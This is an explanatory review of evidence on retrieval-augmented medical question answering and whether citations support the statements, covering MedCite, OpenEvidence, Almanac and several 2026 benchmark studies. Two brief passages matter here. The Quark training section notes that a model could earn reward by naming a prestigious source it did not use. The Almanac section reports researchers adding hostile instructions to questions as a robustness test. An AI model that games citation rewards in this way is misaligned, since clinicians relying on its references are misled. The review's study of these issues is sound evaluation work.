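Some systems add citations after writing the answer. They split the answer into statements and search for a source for each one, and they can log the statement, the candidate documents and the one chosen. Because the search starts from the finished statement, it may well find supporting text. But unless that text was also in the prompt, the model did not have it when writing, so the citation cannot show where the statement came from. The search also favours documents that resemble the statement, so the system may cite a source that seems to support a false claim and miss a better study.

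In some systems, the model first copies relevant sentences word for word from the retrieved passages, then writes its answer from these quotations. This method's citations are the easiest to check, because software can compare each quotation with the stored document and reject any that don't match. Clinicians can also read a sentence or two instead of a whole page. But an exact quotation can still omit an exception stated in the next sentence, or come from the rule for a different condition. The model can also add information that isn't in the quotations when it writes the answer.

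### MedCite's comparison

Wang, Tan and colleagues compared adding citations while writing an answer with adding them afterwards, and built MedCite, which does both. MedCite's language model first cites the passages in its prompt. The software then searches PubMed again for each statement, has a language model select from the results, and merges the two sets of citations.

They tested the methods on biomedical yes/no questions from a collection called BioASQ, asking for an explanation as well. An automated judge rated whether the citations supported each statement. Recall is the share of statements that their citations, taken together, fully support. Precision is the share of citations that support at least part of their statement. The F1 score combines the two and is low if either is low:

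F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Model | When the system cites | Correct yes/no answers | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | While answering | 85.0% | 32.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | Afterwards | 72.1% | 67.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | Both (MedCite) | 85.0% | 71.7 |
| GPT-4o | While answering | 92.6% | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o | Afterwards | 87.7% | 80.3 |
| GPT-4o | Both (MedCite) | 92.6% | 84.4 |

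Accuracy is lower in the "afterwards" rows because the models answered without any retrieved passages, not because of citing. The cleanest comparison is between "while answering" and "both", which differ only in their citations. The second search more than doubled Llama's F1 score and raised GPT-4o's by 32 points. The resulting citations support the answers much better, but they aren't necessarily more faithful.

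A system's citations can score well even when many of its answers are wrong. Without retrieved passages, GPT-4o correctly answered only 50.6% of the questions in PubMedQA, a set based on research abstracts, yet the citations added afterwards had an F1 score of 79.0. Wang, Tan and colleagues point out that a citation can support a hallucinated statement, even one irrelevant to the question.

The best search method for writing an answer may not be the best for finding its citations. In a separate test with Llama, keyword search had a citation precision of 80%, against 67% for dense search. For a claim about chlorotoxin, dense search returned a paper on calitoxin, a different toxin. Keyword search followed by dense reranking did slightly better than keyword search alone.

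The scores are approximate. Wang, Tan and colleagues compared several automated judges with doctors using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The best judges' agreement with doctors was 0.62 on recall and 0.54 on precision, compared with 0.83 and 0.66 among the doctors. This agreement is high enough to trust score differences of 30 points, but not of two or three.

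### Training a model to cite authoritative sources

MedCite changes the software around the model. In *Quark Medical Alignment*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead trained Alibaba's medical model, Quark, to cite better while answering. They had found that the model could not reliably distinguish a popular health article from a clinical guideline when given plain retrieved text, so they labelled each passage with its source, publication date and authority level (A for guidelines and textbooks) and instructed the model to prioritise level A.

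They then trained the model on examples of well-cited answers. It named an authoritative source in 17% of test cases after training on 200 examples, and in 76% after training on 1,000. More examples did not raise this rate further, so they settled on about 1,000 hand-checked examples.

The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. Under simple scoring rules, an answer gained a point for naming a source correctly and another if the source came from an approved set of documents. It lost points for wrong names, sources outside the set, repetition and invented references. A later version added a point for attributing the information to the right source.

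Under the later rules, the share of answers with citations rose from 31% at step 100 of training to 60% at step 700, when citation accuracy was 96%. Fifty steps later, the share had dropped to 32% and accuracy to 90%, so the result depends heavily on when training stops. Xu and colleagues' rules rely on techniques such as text matching, which can catch a misspelt or invented textbook but cannot judge whether the textbook supports the statement. Their definition of accuracy does not require that support either. A model can earn points under such rules by naming a prestigious source it did not use.

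### Searching more than once

A single search can miss information needed to answer a complicated question. For a patient on apixaban who is about to start itraconazole, the first search might return only the dosing rule. In a system that searches repeatedly, the model could read that passage, write a follow-up query about the interaction, and then answer using both results. *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Medicine with Iterative Follow-up Questions* (2024) proposed this approach for medicine when most medical systems searched only once.

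Xu and colleagues use software to prepare training material. When several strong models disagree about a difficult question, the software searches medical databases in several steps and builds a reference answer from what it finds.

When a model writes its own follow-up queries, its weights influence which evidence is retrieved. To trace the answer, a reader therefore needs every query and result in order, as well as the final citations. If a query written after the first search wrongly treats the patient as having a clot, later searches may return accurate passages about treating clots, and each citation in the answer could support its statement even though the patient has no clot.

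### Almanac and OpenEvidence

Almanac (Zakka, Chaurasia and colleagues, 2023) is an early clinical system that fetched pages from a fixed list of approved websites, split them into chunks of 1,000 tokens, by section where possible, and stored them as vectors. Only chunks with a similarity score above 0.83 went to the language model, which wrote an answer with citations in the text. If no chunk passed, the model was prompted to reply that it had too little information.

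Physicians compared Almanac's answers with ChatGPT's on 130 questions. Almanac scored 18 percentage points higher on factuality. Part of that difference reflects the citations, because the graders' definition of factuality included giving a valid source, which ChatGPT did only 56% of the time. The physicians still preferred ChatGPT's answers 57% of the time, although in a later evaluation with 314 questions Almanac did better on preference too.

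The similarity threshold also helped Almanac resist hostile instructions, though this was unplanned. When the researchers added such instructions to the questions, the extra text pushed the similarity scores below 0.83 and Almanac declined to answer. It passed 95% of these tests, while ChatGPT passed none. But both systems failed every time when the researchers removed key words from five patient descriptions. The threshold can miss such omissions because a passage can still closely match an incomplete question.

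OpenEvidence has far more users. In *OpenEvidence*, a review in a medical library journal, Philip and Kurian (2026) write that the platform uses retrieval-augmented generation, links to its sources, and has partnerships with journals including *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. However, they cite the Almanac paper for the retrieval design, and that paper describes a different system. They do not explain how OpenEvidence selects passages or whether it adds citations during or after writing, so a clinician reading their review cannot tell which kinds of citation error to expect.

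In July, OpenEvidence (2026) introduced EvidenceGrade, which displays the strength of the cited evidence beneath each answer. According to Pennic (2026), it uses GRADE, a standard framework for rating the certainty of medical evidence. The grade describes only the evidence, so a sentence can still cite a strong trial that does not support it.

OpenEvidence says its Darwin model scored 100% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*). MedQA tests the choice of answer, not the citations. In December, the company offered to connect its platform to any US health system's electronic records without licence or integration fees (Pennic, 2026, *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System*). Access to a patient's chart could help a question-answering system find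 evidence that fits that patient.

The best figures on use come from a study published in *JAMA* in October 2026. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that the number of clinicians using OpenEvidence each month grew from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. The 950,000 US clinicians in the study submitted 270 million queries over that period, and about half concerned clinical decisions. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, and *JAMA*'s publisher licenses content to the platform, as Iamedicale notes in *OpenEvidence* (2026). The study did not measure whether the answers were correct. Depending on the specialty, 35% to 88% of questions fell outside the clinician's own field, where a wrong answer is harder to spot.

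## Does retrieval make medical answers more accurate?

Neither a large number of users nor a citation is evidence that a tool's answers are right. To measure what retrieval contributes, researchers have to give the same model the same questions with and without retrieved passages. In such tests, retrieval raised accuracy when the document collection was small and contained the answers, but in the most detailed study so far it made two models slightly worse.

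### What eighteen experts found

In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) surveyed 29 medical papers and built a typical system from common choices. It used MedCPT, a search model for biomedical text, to search PubMed, Wikipedia, textbooks, clinical guidelines and the clinical reference StatPearls. The 16 best-matching passages went into the prompt of one of two 2024 models, OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Each model answered 200 questions with and without the passages. Half were questions that patients had sent to doctors through an online consultation service, and half were long case descriptions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

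Eighteen medical experts then made 80,502 judgements. For each question, they had a list of "must-have" statements, the facts that a correct answer needs to contain. They compared every retrieved passage with every must-have statement for its question, and matched the references in the answers to the passages they came from. They also marked each statement in the answers as true or false and checked which must-have statements the answers included. These judgements show whether the search failed or the model misused good passages, which a single score for the final answer cannot show.

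Only 22% of the passages the search returned were relevant, even though a passage counted as relevant if it supported just part of one must-have statement. For 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages was relevant. Together, the passages covered a third of the must-have statements. Results were worst for the exam-style questions, where 15% of passages were relevant, because a long case description contains many details that can mislead the search.

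The models also selected poorly from the retrieved passages. The average prompt contained about 3.5 relevant passages. GPT-4o cited 1.8 of them, along with 2.6 irrelevant ones, while Llama cited 1.2 relevant passages and 1.6 irrelevant ones. Llama also gave many references that were not among the retrieved passages, and the researchers could not verify the existence of 77% of these.

An answer counted as factual only if every statement in it was true. With retrieval, the share of GPT-4o's answers that met this standard fell six percentage points from 68%, and Llama's fell one point from 39.5%. The share of individual statements that were true fell by less than two points for both models. GPT-4o included almost as many must-have statements with retrieval as without it, but the share that Llama included fell by 5.4 points.

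A six-point drop on 200 questions is only twelve answers, and the experts agreed only moderately about which statements were true (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.51, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The result is therefore weak evidence that retrieval harms factuality, but good evidence that this common design did not bring the large improvement its users expect. Accuracy also fell on the full set of exam questions from which the researchers drew their sample, from 71.1% to 70.5% for GPT-4o and from 49.4% to 45.8% for Llama.

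Irrelevant passages seem to have caused part of the loss. When Llama cited a relevant passage, 93.8% of its statements were true, compared with 85.5% when it cited an irrelevant one. For GPT-4o, the figures were 97.1% and 95.2%. However, the questions on which the search fails may simply be harder, so a better comparison uses only the must-have statements that no retrieved passage supported. Retrieval led both models to leave out more of these. Llama included 51.3% of them without retrieval and 44.8% with it, and GPT-4o included 64.2% and 62.1%.

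Kim and colleagues also looked at individual errors. One patient asked for the safest amount of Advil (ibuprofen) to take at one time. With retrieval, GPT-4o answered 400 mg, probably because several retrieved studies used that as their standard dose, although they were not designed to find the safest one. GPT-4o also initially classified a prolactin level of 28 ng/mL as normal, but changed its answer after receiving a passage with an upper limit of 25, which did not fit the question. When a patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned text about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama described the character.

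### Repairing the search

Kim and colleagues tried two fixes. They trained a version of Llama on the experts' judgements to filter out irrelevant passages, and they tested query rewriting, in which the model first drafts an answer without retrieval and the software then searches with the draft instead of the question. A draft that names a likely disease and its treatment probably resembles a textbook passage more closely than a case description does. On MedQA, rewriting raised the share of passages that the filter accepted from 13% to 32%. As with follow-up queries, a mistaken draft can misdirect the search.

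They tested the repairs on five sets of multiple-choice questions. These are Llama's results with up to 32 passages per question:

| Question set | No retrieval | Ordinary retrieval | Retrieval with both repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 67.2% | 63.6% | 74.0% |
| MMLU (medical questions) | 73.8% | 73.8% | 80.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (medical questions) | 62.0% | 64.2% | 63.1% |
| MedMCQA | 52.8% | 62.0% | 64.8% |
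| MedXpertQA | 13.6% | 18.0% | 21.8% |

On MedQA, ordinary retrieval lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while the repaired version raised it by 6.8. The largest gain over no retrieval was 12 points, on MedMCQA, but ordinary retrieval alone gained 9.2. On MMLU-Pro, ordinary retrieval did slightly better than the repaired version. The effect of retrieval therefore varies widely between question sets, even with the same model and collection.

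GPT-4o improved less with both repairs, gaining up to 3.4 points on MedMCQA and 6.6 on MedXpertQA, the hardest set. It showed no significant gain on the other three sets, where it already scored between 86% and 93% without retrieval. Ordinary retrieval lowered its scores on those three.

### One guideline instead of millions of articles

Search is much easier when the collection is a single document that contains the answers. For *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 questions from the 156-page German guideline on oral cavity cancer. Their software combined keyword and dense search, reranked the results and put the best five passages in the prompt. The search found 92% of the guideline sections the researchers had marked as correct, whereas the passages in the study by Kim and colleagues covered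 only a third of the must-have statements.

Five models answered the questions with and without the guideline. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 judged each answer against a reference answer and rated its accuracy from 1 to 5. It also flagged hallucinations, meaning invented details or claims that contradicted the reference answer or established knowledge.

| Model | Accuracy without guideline | Accuracy with guideline | Answers with hallucinations, without guideline | Answers with hallucinations, with guideline |
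|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.40 | 4.34 | 36% | 4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.52 | 4.38 | 64% | 4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.62 | 4.34 | 58% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.08 | 4.44 | 26% | 2% |
| GPT-5 | 4.18 | 4.48 | 28% | 4% |

On average, accuracy rose by 0.64 points and hallucinations fell from 42% of answers to 4%. When the researchers skipped the search and gave DeepSeek the right section, it scored 4.96 with no hallucinations, so better retrieval could remove some of the remaining errors.

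The reference answers came from the same guideline that the models received, so a model without it could lose marks for not knowing how the guideline grades a recommendation, even if its advice was medically sound. The test measures how well a model reproduces the guideline, which matters to a German surgeon who is expected to follow it. The result probably overstates how much retrieval improves accuracy on medical questions in general.

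The scoring is open to doubt as well. Three surgeons also rated the answers and found a similar gain in accuracy. The researchers had removed the citations to hide which answers used the guideline, but the surgeons could still tell 98.5% of the time. Vollmer and colleagues therefore relied more on the automated judge, but they had checked its ratings against those of the same surgeons, so its ratings may reflect their preferences. A preference for longer answers can't explain the gain, because retrieval cut the average answer from 484 words to 264. The number of hallucinations also depends heavily on how they are counted. In an earlier round of scoring, human reviewers had flagged hallucinations in only 1.3% of the answers Mistral gave without the guideline, whereas the judge flagged them in 36%.

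Prabha, Collaco and colleagues (2026) reported a more modest gain in *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support*. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash about 360 pages of advice for patients recovering from surgery. The model answered 102 of 120 clinical questions correctly without retrieval (85.0%) and 110 with it (91.7%), but the difference was not statistically significant. Fine-tuning, or further training on example questions and answers, did about as well as retrieval (90.8%). Only the combination of the two (96.7%) was significantly better than the plain model.

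The overall scores in that study give a very different impression, at 68% without retrieval and 91.3% with it. They cover 150 questions, including 30 unrelated to surgery that the system was supposed to decline. The researchers gave the retrieval version instructions about safety and when to decline, but gave the plain model only the questions, and it answered all 30 unrelated ones. The retrieval version got 35 more questions right than the plain model, and 27 of those were refusals of unrelated questions.

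### Stronger models and repeated searches

In the oral cancer test, the two strongest models, DeepSeek and GPT-5, gained too little from retrieval to rule out chance, perhaps partly because they had less room to improve on a five-point scale. Even a strong model can gain a lot when the questions go beyond what it knows. On 25 further questions from the same guideline, GPT-5 gained 0.64 points and DeepSeek gained 1.24, as much as the best of the weaker models.

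*Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* (Wind, Sopa and colleagues, 2025) is the widest comparison of models. It tested 25 models on 104 radiology questions, using Radiopaedia, a peer-reviewed online reference, as the source for retrieval. On average, the models answered 67% of questions correctly without retrieval, 69% with a single search and 75% with a system that searched repeatedly. That system investigated each answer option separately, rewrote its queries when necessary, and compiled a report with evidence for and against each option.

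Mistral Large rose from 72% without retrieval to 81% with repeated searches. Among the strongest models, GPT-5 scored 82% without retrieval, 80% with one search and 88% with repeated searches. DeepSeek-R1 scored 82%, 79% and 80% in the same three conditions. With only 104 questions, differences of this size in a single model could easily be due to chance, but the smaller average gain among very large models fits the results from the other studies.

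Repeated searching may not explain all of the increase. GPT-4o-mini wrote the reports that all 25 models received, so the smallest models got help from a more capable model as well as from Radiopaedia. The system also needed a list of possible answers to investigate, and clinicians' questions seldom include one.

A radiologist judged the retrieved material relevant for 48 of the 104 questions, using a standard that allowed no incorrect or off-topic content. On those 48 questions, average accuracy rose from 68% to 81%. The overall averages imply a gain of only three or four points on the other 56. The models still answered most of those correctly, which suggests they relied largely on knowledge from training.

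Vollmer and colleagues cite a 2025 meta-analysis by Liu, McCoy and Wright, which combined the results of many biomedical studies and found a moderate overall benefit from retrieval, with an odds ratio of 1.35 (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.53). At that ratio, a model that is 70% accurate without retrieval would be about 76% accurate with it. This average does not separate searches that find the answer from searches that do not, and it predates the strongest current models.

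The evidence is thinner in some fields than summaries suggest. Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer’s disease*, reviewed eleven studies and concluded that retrieval "improved usability without improving accuracy". Only one of the eleven tested a retrieval system, which 20 caregivers rated 83.8 out of 100 for usability, compared with 72.5 for ChatGPT. The review reports no measurement of the system's accuracy, so it doesn't show whether retrieval improved it.

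None of these comparisons with and without retrieval tested a leading 2026 model. The newest OpenAI model tested was GPT-5, from 2025. Clinicians who use a current model with retrieval therefore have little direct evidence of how much retrieval improves its accuracy.

### OpenEvidence against general-purpose models

A heated dispute in 2026 about medical accuracy concerned complete products. Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared general-purpose models with two specialised tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, the latter part of a widely used clinical reference, in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*. *Nature Medicine* published a revised version on 12 June 2026.

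*Generalist Versus Specialist*, a news article by Spichak in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, reports that the published study used GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as the general models. All the systems answered 500 questions from MedQA and HealthBench, a set of health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. A panel of three AI models assessed the answers. According to the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026), one reviewer of the first version found "fundamental flaws" in the design but thought the study's basic observation about high test scores "may be directionally correct". Reviewers also objected that the general models could have learned the test answers during training.

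In response, the researchers added 100 questions from physicians' real queries. Twelve physicians graded the answers for correctness, completeness, clarity and safety. Three of them rated each answer, without knowing which system had produced it. The general models scored higher on these questions too.

OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and a public apology. It accused the researchers of a "massive undisclosed conflict of interest", saying they had asked for access to its software to build a competing product and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Eric Oermann, the senior researcher, replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed relevant interests as the journal and their institution required. Spichak gives no date for the alleged request, but notes that the team first submitted the paper on 1 December 2025. UpToDate objected that the sample was small, that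 others could not reproduce the study, and that it lacked a rigorous clinical standard for correct answers. The researchers had published their grading criteria and some sample questions, but not the full set.

A conflict of interest would justify examining the study more closely but would not by itself make the scores wrong. The objection about training data is serious for MedQA and HealthBench but much weaker for the 100 real queries. Two outside experts, Adam Rodman and Marzyeh Ghassemi, told Spichak that the test on real queries was the most convincing part of the study. Ghassemi added that the format favoured general models because they are more fluent and conversational.

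Later in June, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite result in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on 620 questions that physicians had submitted to OpenEvidence during one week, lightly reworded to protect privacy. In each comparison, a physician in the relevant specialty saw two identically formatted answers, without the systems' names, and chose the better one on five criteria or called them equal. The 149 physicians made 1,156 comparisons.

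The main measure was the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +25, Claude −2, Gemini −2 and GPT-5.5 −21. Ties were common. Physicians judged OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45% of comparisons between the two, less accurate in 15% and equally accurate in 40%. OpenEvidence also led by a smaller margin on a set of 187 HealthBench questions, and it led among physicians who had no account with the company.

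OpenEvidence had a large part in this study as well. It helped plan the data collection, emailed the physicians and paid those who took part. Of the 12,000 it contacted, 1.2% completed the evaluation. The researchers had no affiliation with the company, analysed the results without knowing which system was which, and published all the questions, answers and ratings. Critics can therefore check the analysis, but the published data cannot correct for any bias in who responded.

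This study measured accuracy by physicians' preferences, not by checking answers against a reference. Physicians took a median of 127 seconds to compare a pair of answers on all five criteria, and those who rated the same pair agreed only modestly after correcting for chance. They did not see the citations in the main analysis, yet they rated OpenEvidence far ahead on source quality (+39). They could judge the sources only from what the text mentioned, so a general impression of quality may have influenced their ratings on several criteria.

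The source of the questions may explain part of the disagreement between the two studies. Each type of system did best on questions from its own users. Feng and colleagues point out that the 100 real queries in the earlier study came from an institution's ChatGPT service, while theirs came from OpenEvidence. Clinicians may ask the two services different kinds of questions. Rodman, for example, uses OpenEvidence to look up a drug dose but prefers a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case.

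Rankings also depend on who judges the answers. Feng and colleagues had the three general models repeat the physicians' comparisons. The models usually picked the same best system as the physicians but ranked the others differently, and GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. Rankings by AI judges, such as the panel that assessed answers to the 500 benchmark questions in the *Nature Medicine* study, therefore need checking against those of human experts.

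In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested ten systems in Chinese and found that OpenEvidence's rank varied even within a single benchmark. It came seventh on scenarios that stated the clinical question and first on real laboratory reports, where the system had to recognise the problem for itself. All ten systems answered at least 311 of 319 plain guideline questions correctly, so those questions could not show which systems were better.

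None of these rankings measures the effect of retrieval. OpenEvidence and GPT-5.5 differ in their language models, instructions, collections and writing style, as well as in how they search. Feng and colleagues also left web search on for the general models, so all four systems could retrieve documents. To isolate the effect, someone would have to run OpenEvidence's model without its search, or give a general model the passages that OpenEvidence retrieves. A hospital can use the existing comparisons to choose a product, but not to find out why one product did better.

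### When retrieval helps and when it harms

A simple calculation explains much of the variation. Let *a* be the share of questions that a model answers correctly without retrieval, and *s* the share for which the search finds the needed text. Let *g* be the chance that this text corrects a wrong answer, and *h* the chance that useless text spoils a right one. If the search is equally likely to succeed on easy and hard questions, and nothing else changes the answers, then

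change in accuracy = s(1 − a)g − (1 − s)ah

The same search can help a model that scores low on a test and hurt one that scores high, because the high scorer has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. Suppose the search finds useful text half the time, useful text corrects half of the wrong answers, and useless text spoils one right answer in 20. A model that scores 60% without retrieval would gain 8.5 points, while one that scores 95% would lose about one point. This matches the results for GPT-4o, which lost accuracy on the exam sets where it was already strong and gained on MedXpertQA.

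The value of *a* depends on the question as much as on the model. For a widely repeated rule such as the apixaban dose in atrial fibrillation, *a* is probably high, so retrieval adds little accuracy and can do harm if it returns the dose for another condition. But a model that finished training before December 2025 cannot have learned from its training text that US sales of Andexxa had ended. For a question about that, *a* is close to zero however capable the model is, and a search of current FDA notices could supply the answer.

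New drugs are the clearest case for retrieval. Kim and colleagues cite a test in which six leading models consistently did poorly on questions about newly approved drugs. Local protocols, such as a hospital's first-choice antibiotics, are another strong case, because public training text rarely contains them. But this second case rests more on reasoning than measurement, since the collections in these studies came from published sources and none of the studies tested a hospital's private protocols.

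Developers can make retrieval more likely to help by keeping the collection small and relevant, filtering the passages, and testing the system with and without retrieval on the questions its users ask. Kim and colleagues also suggest systems that search only when the model's own knowledge seems insufficient. This would avoid spoiling answers the model already gets right, but it requires a model that can detect gaps in its knowledge. Models often produce an unsupported answer instead, and if a model gives last year's recommendation with high confidence, nothing would trigger a search for this year's.

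## Do the cited sources support the statements?

Accuracy scores cannot establish premise 3, that the citations support the statements, because a system can cite the wrong paper for a right answer or a supporting paper for a wrong one. Researchers have to check whether each cited source exists and whether it supports the statement beside it. Retrieval has made invented sources rare, but unsupported statements are still common.

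### Does the source exist?

Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, checked all 4,979 references that OpenEvidence returned for 150 standard prompts. They confirmed none as fabricated and found attribution errors in three abstracts. Most references were recent and came from high-impact journals. If one reference in a thousand were invented, a sample this size would contain about five, so the result is strong evidence that OpenEvidence rarely invents sources.

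A retrieval system has an advantage here because software can copy the title and link from a stored record, so the model doesn't have to write them. *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), an article by researchers at Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes an early test of five models. Four often gave web addresses that did not work, while the one that searched the web first did not have this problem. Retrieval does not guarantee verifiable references, though, as Llama's results in the study by Kim and colleagues showed.

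Lotan and colleagues did not assess whether the references supported OpenEvidence's clinical statements. They reported an average of 33 references per answer, so checking them would be a lot of work for a reader.

### What counts as support

The usual standard comes from Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. They call a statement "attributable to identified sources" if it passes a simple test. Let s be the statement, t the time at which someone reads it, and P the passages the system supplies. Then s is attributable to P if a generic hearer would, with a chosen level of confidence, agree that

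"According to P, s"

where s has the meaning it has at time t. One of their examples uses a passage with George Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the release date of his first solo album, November 1968. The statement that Harrison was 25 when the album came out passes the test, although the passage never gives his age and the reader has to work it out.

The sentence "He was 25 years old" can't be checked until someone specifies who he was and when. Likewise, the clinical answer "The dose is 2.5 mg twice daily" must specify that the drug is apixaban and that the patient has atrial fibrillation, is 82 and weighs 58 kg before anyone can compare it with the drug label.

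Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left truth out of the standard, and they suggest measuring the quality of the source separately. The standard is vague about how much the hearer may already know. In another of their examples, a passage gives the running times of three films, and the statement gives the total for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy. To check the total, the reader has to know that these three films make up the trilogy. Clinicians bring far more background knowledge than this to a drug label, which is a problem when a language model judges support on their behalf.

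### Recall and precision

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, used this standard to score citations by recall and precision, as the MedCite study did later. Recall is again the share of statements that their citations fully support, but precision is stricter:

citation precision = (F + J) / N

N is the number of citations in the answer, and F is the number that fully support their statement alone. J counts citations that support only part of a statement, provided that its citations together support all of it and none does so alone. Here is an invented answer about apixaban with four statements and five citations:

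| Statement | What each cited source supports | Fully supported? |
|---|---|---|
| The dose is 2.5 mg twice daily for patients with at least two of the three characteristics. | Label, section 2.1: everything. A review of warfarin: nothing. | Yes |
| Apixaban lowers the risk of stroke, and patients on 2.5 mg should avoid itraconazole. | A clinical trial: the first half. The label's section on interactions: the second half. | Yes, jointly |
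| The lower dose is 2.5 mg and prevents strokes as well as the higher one. | Label, section 2.1: the first half. | No |
| Patients need a kidney test every year. | No source cited. | No |

Recall is 2/4, or 50%. For precision, F is 1 and J is 2, which gives 3/5, or 60%. The label citation in the third row does not count because half of its statement remains unsupported. The MedCite study counted any citation that supports part of its statement, and under that rule the same answer would have a precision of 4/5, or 80%, which is 20 points higher.

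Liu and colleagues had people judge the citations, whereas *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) uses an entailment model, a program trained to decide whether one text implies another. Gao and colleagues showed that a system can get almost perfect recall and precision just by copying out the top search result and citing it, however little this answers the question. They therefore also scored fluency and correctness. Liu and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in four search engines in early 2023, where the engines with the most precise citations gave the answers that people rated least useful. They suspected that these engines were copying or closely paraphrasing web pages. Four engines are too few to establish a general rule.

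### SourceCheckup

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, built SourceCheckup to measure how well cited sources support the statements in medical answers. It generates medical questions, collects a model's answers and sources, splits each answer into statements, and has a language model compare the statements with the sources. They used it to test seven models on 800 questions, which produced 58,000 pairs of statements and sources.

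Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited, and sometimes the sources contradicted them. GPT-4o with web search did better, but about 30% of its statements lacked support, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement. A single unsupported statement counts against the whole answer, so scores for whole answers are bound to look worse than scores for statements.

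These figures describe old models. GPT-4o came out in 2024, and the earlier version of the study, which Stanford HAI describes, used even older models. That version has the clearest examples of the errors. GPT-4 with retrieval recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current in one direction, but its source covered only biphasic ones, which send it in both. Another answer stated that the criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to all groups, and cited a source that had concluded the opposite. Both statements count as unsupported, although only the second was contradicted by its source.

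Doctors checked the automated verdicts in both versions. In the earlier version, GPT-4 agreed with the doctors' consensus more often than the doctors agreed with each other. This comparison somewhat favors GPT-4, because a consensus reduces the effect of individual doctors' mistakes. Still, it is reasonable evidence that the high rate of unsupported statements was not just a result of poor automated judging.

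### Fourteen models and four guidelines

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a more recent and more demanding test in *Verifiable by Construction*. They asked whether a clinician could check every claim in an answer from the quotations beside it, without opening another document. In September 2026 they reported results for fourteen models from six developers.

The sources were four American guidelines, covering heart disease prevention, high blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. The researchers chose 74 subsections and had GPT-4o-mini write three questions from each, 222 in all. In each set, one question asked for a fact, one described a patient, and one asked how to discuss the subject with a patient. The model DeepSeek-V4-Flash then selected relevant guideline sections for each question. All fourteen models being compared received the same sections, so differences in search could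 not affect the comparison. The researchers instructed the models to answer in two or three short sentences and attach a short word-for-word quotation to each claim.

Zhang and colleagues passed every answer through a series of checks, which they call a claim funnel. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, shows how it works:

- **Finding the claims.** Software split the answers into 674 sentences, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash picked out the 658 that made a checkable clinical claim.
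- **Citation.** A citation counted only for the nearest claim before it. By this rule, 645 claims had one.
- **Exact wording.** Software searched the cited section for each quotation, ignoring small differences in formatting. All 1,065 of Opus 5's quotations passed, so 645 claims remained.
- **Support.** DeepSeek-V4-Flash received the question, the claim and its quotations, and nothing else. It judged that the quotations fully supported 244 claims, partly supported 399 and did not support 2. They contradicted none.

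Opus 5 had therefore put a genuine quotation beside 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them.

The researchers then tested whether the missing support was in the guideline sections Opus 5 had received. For 345 of the 399 partly supported claims, the problem was a detail that the quotation did not mention. DeepSeek-V4-Flash searched the same sections for passages that covered the missing detail and found them for 316 claims. This raised the number of supported claims from 244 to 560 of 658, or 85.1%. The sections supported most of what Opus 5 wrote, but it had often quoted too little of the text or the wrong part.

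| Share of all claims | Claude Opus 5 (658 claims) | GPT-5.4 (536 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| Has a citation | 98.0% | 99.8% |
| Has an exact quotation | 98.0% | 98.3% |
| Quotation supports at least part of the claim | 97.7% | 98.3% |
| Quotation supports all of the claim | 37.1% | 75.6% |
| Full support after a search for better quotations | 85.1% | 92.7% |

The last row is less certain than the one above it. Two people checked a sample of the original verdicts on support, but they did not check the later search for better quotations.

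Claims by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 were fully supported twice as often as claims by Opus 5. Part of the reason is that Opus 5 wrote longer sentences, and a sentence with more details needs more evidence. Just over half of its quoted claims had 35 words or more, compared with 29% of GPT-5.4's. But GPT-5.4 was also ahead among claims of similar length. If Opus 5 had written the same mix of short and long claims as GPT-5.4 and kept its own support rate for each length, the rate for its quoted claims would have risen only from 38% to about 45%, compared with 77% for GPT-5.4.

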